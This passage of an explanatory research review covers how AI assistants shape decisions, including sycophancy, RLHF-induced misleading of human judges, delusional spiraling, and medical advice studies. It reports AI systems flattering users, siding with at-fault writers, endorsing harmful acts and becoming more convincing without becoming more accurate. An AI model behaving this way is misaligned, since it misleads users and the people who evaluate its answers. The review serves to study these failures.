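Whichever behaviour developers choose, Pradhan and colleagues argue that a model should say when its own position is shaping its advice. A useful disclosure would include which side the model favours on the question, how strongly, and the fact that informed people disagree. For the woman with the savings, it might read: "I tend to favour shares over property, and my reply may give the risks of property more space." A general notice that AI can be biased would not be enough, because users couldn't tell from it which way to correct.

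An assistant's disclosure of its opinion also has to be accurate. A model's position can depend on how the question is asked, and Pradhan and colleagues cite research suggesting that models summarise the range of their own answers poorly. An evaluator could check a disclosure by repeating the question with users on opposite sides and comparing the model's stated view with its measured influence. This works for any model that outsiders can query, whereas a probe requires access to the model's activations.

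Sonnet's replies show that a model can disclose its view while giving advice. But the replies that disclosed a view favored one side at least as strongly as those that did not, so disclosure would not make the advice more balanced. The case of the sponsored books suggests that it might not make users much more cautious either.

Developers could instead try to remove the model's position from its advice. Pradhan and colleagues simulated a system that used the probe to detect disagreement with the user and replaced the reply with a steered one. It detected 51 to 77% of disagreements, depending on the model, and wrongly intervened in 19 to 34% of the other cases. Even a perfect version would still give slanted advice, because steering the models away from their own side made them follow the user more.

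Users can avoid much of the problem by asking for the strongest argument for each side before they mention their own opinion. All six models did this well, and their arguments showed almost no sign of which side they had picked. The woman with £10,000 could ask for the best case for shares and the best case for property before saying which she prefers. These studies did not test whether people decide better this way, and she would still have to weigh the two arguments herself.

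## Assistants that take the user's side

A sycophantic assistant gives the woman with £10,000 reasons to buy shares or property, whichever she already leans towards. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people on opposite sides of a decision ended up closer together after talking to such an assistant, although many researchers fear that sycophantic assistants push people further in the direction they already lean.

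### How training on approval rewards agreement

Training on human ratings, which can make assistants sycophantic, usually has three steps. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies get high scores from the reward model.

This last step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one takes the user's side, and raters pick that one 55% of the time. The reward model will give it the higher score, so an assistant trained to maximise the score may take the user's side almost every time. According to *Helpful, harmless, honest*, sycophancy can be a by-product of training for helpfulness, because a reply that assumes the user is right seems more helpful.

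*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that assistants take the user's side. Assistants from several developers changed their answers when users doubted them. In a large set of human comparisons, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

Training on human approval can also reward errors that are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people with limited time to judge models' answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After this training, the models convinced the judges more often but were no more accurate, and the judges accepted more wrong answers. A user who can't check an answer is in the same position.

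In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

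### How a rational user could come to believe something false

Some people have become convinced of bizarre ideas during long conversations with chatbots. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, report that one project has documented almost 300 such cases. They built a mathematical model to find out whether this could happen even to a user who reasons perfectly from what she hears. Each round of conversation has four steps:

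1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. If she is 70% sure that they are, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, each of which may point towards the truth or away from it.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may make something up.
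4. She updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

In the simulations, the user starts out undecided, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Every fact she hears therefore changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she must hear 12 more facts pointing away from the truth than towards it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is less than 1%.

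A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. If she states the false opinion, a chatbot that always looks for support finds at least one fact in its favour 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial one. If she states the true opinion, she hears a fact against it only 16% of the time. While she is undecided, the two effects cancel out. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she states it so often that most of the facts she hears support it. Three misleading facts in a row at the start would make her 77% sure, and the conversation would then tend to move her further from the truth.

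Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts, the share of simulated users who became 99% sure of a falsehood rose with the share of sycophantic replies, reaching half when every reply was sycophantic. Making just 10% of replies sycophantic raised the share of these users significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made such false certainty less common but did not prevent it.

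The simulations show that careful reasoning is not enough to protect a user, but they can't show how often real users spiral. The simulated user discusses one question with the chatbot for 100 rounds and has no other source of information about it. A real person can also get facts from a newspaper or a doctor that the chatbot did not select. The simulated user also begins with no opinion, and Chandra and colleagues note that spirals are rarer when she starts more confident of the truth.

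### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe a related problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A user states a guess and asks for evidence, and the assistant produces examples that would be typical if the guess were right. The user mistakes them for independent evidence.

Suppose many people guess whether a bag's marbles are 60% red or 60% blue, and half guess each way. The assistant shows each person a marble from the kind of bag she guessed, not from the real one. Someone who guessed red sees a red marble 60% of the time, which raises her belief in red from 50% to 60%, and a blue one 40% of the time, which lowers it to 40%. On average, it rises to 52%. People who guessed blue become more confident of blue by the same amount, so the group is no closer to the truth. If the assistant keeps showing marbles chosen this way, nearly everyone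 becomes sure of her first guess, and half of them are wrong.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers must be even. Many people first guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. The results depended on how the chatbot chose the sequences:

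| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9 | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who were given random sequences instead found the rule five times as often.

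However, nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that an ordinary assistant left people worse off than working alone. The differences in confidence also came mostly from the groups whose guesses the chatbot contradicted. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points, whereas the theory predicts near-certainty after many rounds.

### Taking sides in personal conflicts

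A person who describes a quarrel to an assistant usually tells only her own side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also gave the models statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position on these acts, they endorsed them 47% of the time.

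In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Those whose version took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Written replies that took the reader's side had larger effects, making people feel 43 to 62% more in the right and 21 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

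The other version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, rather than with a neutral one. The two groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale of how right people felt, and that difference could have come from the flattery, the criticism or both. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts either, so some of the people whom the critical chatbot persuaded to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

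Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) got a weaker result in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 1,099 people talk to either a sycophantic or a neutral AI about a conflict with another person. The sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The researchers did not report whether it made people less willing to apologise, so their result does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings.

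The choice of comparison matters just as much in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Batista and Griffiths, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes, and that chatbots changed them only when explicitly told to agree or disagree, and then only sometimes. Rathje and colleagues warn of AI "echo chambers" in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, but their experiments support this warning better for a chatbot built to agree than for an ordinary one.

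### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions people made with and without an ordinary assistant. They recruited 1,510 American adults and used 30 decisions from earlier economic research. Among other things, participants divided money between savings and a fund, decided how much to give to a stranger, estimated a tax bill and said whether they supported a policy. Most of the decisions could affect their pay.

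Each participant made ten of these decisions. She first said which way she was leaning, for example towards giving "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". She then either decided without help or chatted for about three minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The opening message, which she could edit, stated her leaning. In some conversations, the assistant had extra instructions to help her feel confident about that leaning.

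To measure sycophancy, the researchers used another language model to count the considerations that the assistant raised for and against the user's leaning. They then measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The unit is the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's choices normally vary:

| | No assistant | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
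|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that favoured the user's leaning (%) | – | 62 | 77 |
| Gap between the two sides (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, but the gap was still about a fifth smaller (0.22 standard deviations). The two sides moved towards each other by similar amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It grew by a marginally significant amount in one decision, about how much to pay for coffee.

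The more sycophantic assistant removed most of this effect but did not push people further apart than they would have been without an assistant. Extending the trend between the two versions suggests the gap would begin to grow when about 80% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning. This is only a rough estimate, because no version of the assistant was that one-sided.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Of these, 82.3% expected a sycophantic assistant to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann raised the issue of sycophancy just before asking for predictions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

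A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. In the seven tasks with a right answer, the ordinary assistant made people's answers slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the movement was towards the truth. But most of the other decisions depended on taste. If a cautious saver and a bold one both move towards the middle, each may end up with an investment that suits her less well. Assistants that push their own views could narrow the gap this way too. People became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them in decisions without a right answer, but their confidence doesn't show that they had.

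### Why the gap can shrink

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a simple model of two users who begin with different beliefs. The assistant has its own information, *s*. Its goals are to report *s* accurately and to please the user, so it shifts its answer by an amount *b* towards the user's side. An optimist hears *s* + *b* and a pessimist hears *s* − *b*.

Each user expects shading of *b*′ and corrects for it. The optimist therefore treats the advice as *s* + *b* − *b*′, and the pessimist treats it as *s* − *b* + *b*′. Both give a weight of *w* to the corrected advice and 1 − *w* to their original belief. If their beliefs were *D* apart at first, the gap afterwards is

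(1 − *w*)*D* + 2*w*(*b* − *b*′)

Subtracting the original gap *D* gives the change:

change in the gap = *w*[2(*b* − *b*′) − *D*]

If users expect exactly as much sycophancy as there is, *b* − *b*′ is zero and the gap shrinks by *wD*, no matter how sycophantic the assistant is. The gap grows only if the unexpected part of the sycophancy is larger than half the original gap.

Suppose one saver expects shares to return 6% next year and another expects 4%, so *D* is 2 percentage points. The assistant's information points to 5%, and both savers give its advice a weight of 0.4:

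| Actual shading (*b*) | Expected shading (*b*′) | Optimist hears | Pessimist hears | Optimist ends at | Pessimist ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 3.5% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6.5% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 2.4 |

When both savers fully expect the shading, the gap shrinks by 0.8 points. The second row shows that even users who suspect nothing can move closer together. An answer of 5.5% flatters the optimist, but it is still less optimistic than her own belief. In this example, the gap grows only when the assistant's answer is more extreme than the user's own belief and she does not see through it, which happens once *b* − *b*′ exceeds 1.

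Sycophancy still does some harm when users expect it. They rarely know exactly how much an assistant is slanting its answer to agree with them, and in the model this uncertainty makes them give its advice less weight. They therefore learn less than they would from an honest assistant.

The experiment supports the model only indirectly, since nobody measured how much sycophancy participants expected. The gap shrank by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the others. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users know how sycophantic assistants are and discount their advice accordingly. But regular users found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would also shrink the gap.

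### How far the findings conflict

In the experiments, more sycophancy kept people closer to their own side. Cheng and colleagues found this when they compared a flattering assistant with a critical one, and Conlon and Schwardmann found it when they compared two degrees of sycophancy. The main disagreement is about whether an ordinary assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this directly, and their results give little reason to think it does for the kinds of decisions they studied.

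Those decisions were mostly impersonal, however. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister has more reason to want to be right than someone estimating a tax bill. The assistant also knows only what she has told it about the quarrel, so it has less independent information with which to correct her. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

Sycophancy also seems to affect confidence more than choices. In the decisions without a right answer, the more sycophantic assistant raised people's confidence by about 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one. Over all 30 decisions, the more sycophantic assistant left the two sides about as far apart as they would have been without any assistant. This looks like a mild form of the unearned confidence that Batista and Griffiths describe. It could matter later if people who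 feel sure of a decision stop looking for reasons to change it.

A three-minute conversation can't show whether small effects build up. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic AI did not become more certain of their views, and were no more certain than those with the neutral one. They also scored about the same on intellectual humility, which is the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. These results count against a general spiral, but the AI did not remember earlier conversations, which may have made one less likely.

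The trial did find that people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent about as much time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had discussed their problem enough. The effects were small, but friends and relatives are often best placed to notice that an assistant has given bad advice. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user spirals partly because she has nobody else to ask.

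Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. If one user in 1,000 developed a delusion, an experiment with 1,510 people would probably include one or two of them, and their choices would hardly change the average. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean a million people. Experiments with paid volunteers are unlikely to include many people in a mental health crisis, or to last as long as the conversations that preceded the reported delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* cites evidence that people talk to chatbots for longer when the chatbot endorses their delusions. The endorsement may keep them talking, but people with stronger delusions may also talk more and prompt more endorsement.

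The model of Chandra and colleagues is therefore compatible with the shrinking gap. Even in their simulations, most users don't spiral when the chatbot is only mildly sycophantic, and those who know about sycophancy move towards the truth on average. The model is most useful for explaining how the rare cases could arise, while the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is better evidence of what usually happens.

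### Whether users want more agreement

If users always preferred the more sycophantic assistant, competition would push developers towards the levels of sycophancy at which people move apart. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to reuse the AI that wrote them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people mostly said it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

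Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, rated the more sycophantic assistant as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People may like only a limited amount of agreement, and may want more of it when they talk about their feelings than when they are trying to solve a problem.

The two researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with extra instructions. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024, which suggests that developers have not been competing to flatter users more,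 at least in the first reply to an everyday decision. The test doesn't show how models behave after hours of conversation.

### Whether warnings about sycophancy help

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. She spirals much less often than a user who suspects nothing. But when the chatbot can invent facts and 10 to 50% of its replies are sycophantic, she is still more likely to spiral than she would be with an impartial one. Above that range, she quickly notices the pattern and stops believing the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that selects true facts misleads her more often than one that invents them, because its sycophancy is harder to detect. Like the judge who knows that the prosecutor wants convictions, she can't fully correct for the selection just by knowing about it.

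Real users may respond less consistently. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people became more sceptical after noticing sycophancy, while others accepted or even welcomed it. Many may not notice it. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

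A notice that only identifies the adviser as an AI is unlikely to help. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the reply had about the same effect on both groups. Neither they nor Conlon and Schwardmann tested a warning that the assistant tends to agree with its user. The closest evidence comes from the explicit notice that roughly halved a chatbot's influence on political opinions. That notice named the position the chatbot would defend, whereas the position a sycophantic assistant defends depends on the user.

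Too strong a warning could also make people correct too much, as with any biased adviser. Suppose the assistant's information points to 7% and it tells the optimistic saver 7.5%. If a warning leads her to subtract 1.5 points instead of 0.5, she arrives at 6%, which she already believed, and learns nothing from good evidence. A useful warning would have to indicate roughly how far the assistant shifts its answers, which varies between models and topics.

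Here too, the user can avoid some of the problem by not revealing which way she leans, or by asking what evidence would prove her wrong. In the number puzzle, people learned the most when the chatbot chose sequences without regard to their guess. But if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, those may already reveal what she would like to hear.

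## Health advice to patients and doctors

An assistant knows only what the user tells it about an illness. A patient may not know which of her symptoms matter, but a doctor can examine her and ask questions. Many people consult a chatbot before any doctor is involved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of those who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

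### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the use of LLMs for medical advice with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants each read one or two of ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, such as with a sudden severe headache. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants' answers about conditions counted as right if they included at least one from the doctors' list.

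Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, such as that of the National Health Service. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario (%) | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant (%) | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario (%) |
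|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

People who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to a rate of up to 48%. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

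### Where the information got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. One reason is that users left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made it harder for the model to suggest anything else.

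Doctors deal with this problem by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

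Even more information got lost after the model had named a relevant condition. The models named one in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many final answers contained one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

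Leaving out a right suggestion is under-reliance, and it lowered participants' scores. Someone who copied every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice as much as the participants did, but only because the scoring didn't penalize wrong conditions. A real patient who takes every suggestion seriously may spend a night worrying about a brain haemorrhage when she has a migraine. In 31% of conversations, the chatbot never named a relevant condition, so under-reliance can't explain those cases.

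The comparison between people and models is somewhat unfair to the people, because the models received a complete description written by doctors, and a model that lists several possibilities has more chances to include a relevant one. To test the effect of conversation alone, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their performance in a given scenario also did not predict how well real people would do in it, so developers can't replace tests on real patients with simulated ones.

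### Whether newer models change the picture

The models in this trial are more than two years old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to know more medicine. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, however, describes a test of how accurately 22 versions of ChatGPT decided whether to seek care in the cases of 45 real patients. Accuracy rose at first but has hardly improved since GPT-4.

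OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variants. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *CARE-Bench* reports that it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, its recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms. This resembles sycophancy, although the model followed the opinion of family or friends rather than the user's.

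According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context. The objection is fair, but people often left out context in the conversations that Bean and colleagues studied. A larger trial could show whether a newer model does better with real users. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a 6,360-participant trial, completed in July 2025, that compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine.

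### Doctors who received deliberate errors

Doctors should be better at spotting bad medical advice, especially if they know how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

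Three doctors who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps:

| Measure | Recommendations without inserted errors (%) | Errors in three of six cases (%) | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9 | 73.3 | −14.0 |
| Right diagnosis as first choice | 90.5 | 76.1 | −18.3 |

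These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, they lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses in the three cases with errors by about 29 points, from 90.5% to about 62%. Most doctors therefore still reached the right diagnosis, but the errors misled a substantial minority despite their training.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone. All participants had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped. The sample was small, and the cases were fictitious. As in the puzzle experiments, the errors were far more common than a doctor would normally expect.

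Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the test with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received recommendations containing errors in three of six cases, and one group also saw warning signals about how reliable each recommendation was. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Even with a recent model, doctors evidently miss some errors that they can catch when warned.

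### Doctors and students who did better with AI

AI advice usually helps people with medical training when no errors have been deliberately added to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials.

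Medical students can gain even more from AI advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the gains and losses from AI advice. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, a system based on Llama 4 Scout that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

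Chanda and colleagues also calculated the paired rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). The doctors thus missed 61 useful corrections and gave up 17 right answers because of wrong advice. Under-reliance was more common, but accepting a wrong answer from an AI does not necessarily do the same harm as failing to correct one's own. With these figures, over-reliance would do more harm overall if each right answer lost were more than about 3.6 times as harmful as each correction missed.

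The doctors also judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted right advice in 76.9% of cases, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice in only 34.8% of cases when they saw support, compared with 92.0% when they saw none. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 cases, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the source. Still, the result suggests that checking citations gives doctors limited protection, because a source can seem to support a wrong answer.

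### The same evidence in different words

A model can also influence a decision by how it presents true information. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "rhetorical misalignment" for wording that leads people to make worse decisions than the information justifies. For example, a doctor may be more willing to prescribe a treatment after reading that 70% of patients improve than after reading that 30% do not.

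To define the harm, they compare the doctor with a perfectly rational decision-maker, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses whatever has the best expected result. Let *R*₀ be the average payoff without the model's information, *R*\* the payoff if a rational person uses the information, and *R* the payoff that a real person gets after reading the model's text. Then:

- value of the information = *R*\* − *R*₀
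- value that the person actually gets = *R* − *R*₀
- loss from the wording = *R*\* − *R*

Suppose a treatment is worth +1 if it works, −1 if it fails and 0 if the doctor doesn't use it. It works for 40% of patients, so a doctor who knows nothing else should not use it, and *R*₀ is 0. She then learns from a model that it works for 70% of patients with a certain blood marker, who make up half of all patients, and for 10% of the others. A rational doctor treats everyone with the marker and gains 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 per patient. But if the model's output is accurate but emphasizes the 30% failure rate, and she therefore withholds the treatment from half of the patients with the marker, she gains only 0.1 per patient, half of what the same information could have gained her.

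Cheng, Chan and colleagues then asked 162 people who reported medical training to answer questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and answer again. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. With GPT-5.1's analyses, people corrected a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. The corresponding figures were 20.0% and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15.1% and 6.6% for the worst of the small models.

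These results show that the analyses did far more good than harm. They don't show that wording caused the harm, because each model wrote its own analysis, so the content differed as well as the style. For example, one participant gave up a right answer because the AI introduced a misleading suggestion that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers classified, people had deferred to the AI as an expert source, which has more to do with trust than with phrasing.

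In a second test, the researchers tried to keep the evidence the same by giving every model the same neutral factual claims to write up. DeepSeek V3.1 then answered the exam questions from each text twice, once instructed to reason like the rational decision-maker and once to show typical human biases. The rational version's advantage was less than 1 percentage point with texts by the five larger models and 3.0 to 6.4 points with texts by the three small models.

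This is weak evidence that wording affects people, since both readers were simulated. The texts also can't all have contained exactly the same evidence, because the rational reader scored 93.6% with the text by Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 74.9% with the text by one of the small models, which had probably left out or garbled some of the claims. For large current models, the test suggests that wording alone rarely changes the answer to an exam question. Wording may matter more when no answer is clearly right, such as when a patient weighs a small chance of a cure against severe side effects.

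### Patients and doctors compared

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both laypeople and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier that was right on 10 of every 12 pictures labeled each one, and for some participants GPT-4V explained the label in words. With these explanations, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the classifier was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With the label alone, it rose by 8.6 and fell by 14.6. At those rates, the explained advice helps laypeople on average only if it is right more than about 61% of the time.

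The AI helped mostly by reducing false alarms about harmless moles. Accuracy on these moles rose by about 11 points with AI, compared with 6 points overall, so the AI can hardly have improved people's ability to recognise a melanoma.

The 153 primary care doctors in the same study named skin conditions from photographs, and wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a "firewall". But they had named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students, who deferred more than the doctors did on the same task. Xu attributes the difference to how people use an explanation. An expert compares it with what she knows, while for someone with less experience "the explanation itself may become part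 of the evidence".

In all the studies for which the comparison is possible, people would have scored higher by copying the AI every time:

| People and task | Right without AI (%) | Right with AI (%) | Right if they had copied the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming a relevant condition (Bean and colleagues) | Up to 48 | Below 34.5 | About 69 |
| Public, melanoma or mole (Xu and colleagues) | 69.7 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
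| Primary care doctors, skin conditions (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5 | 33.0 | About 79 |
| Dermatology doctors, exam questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
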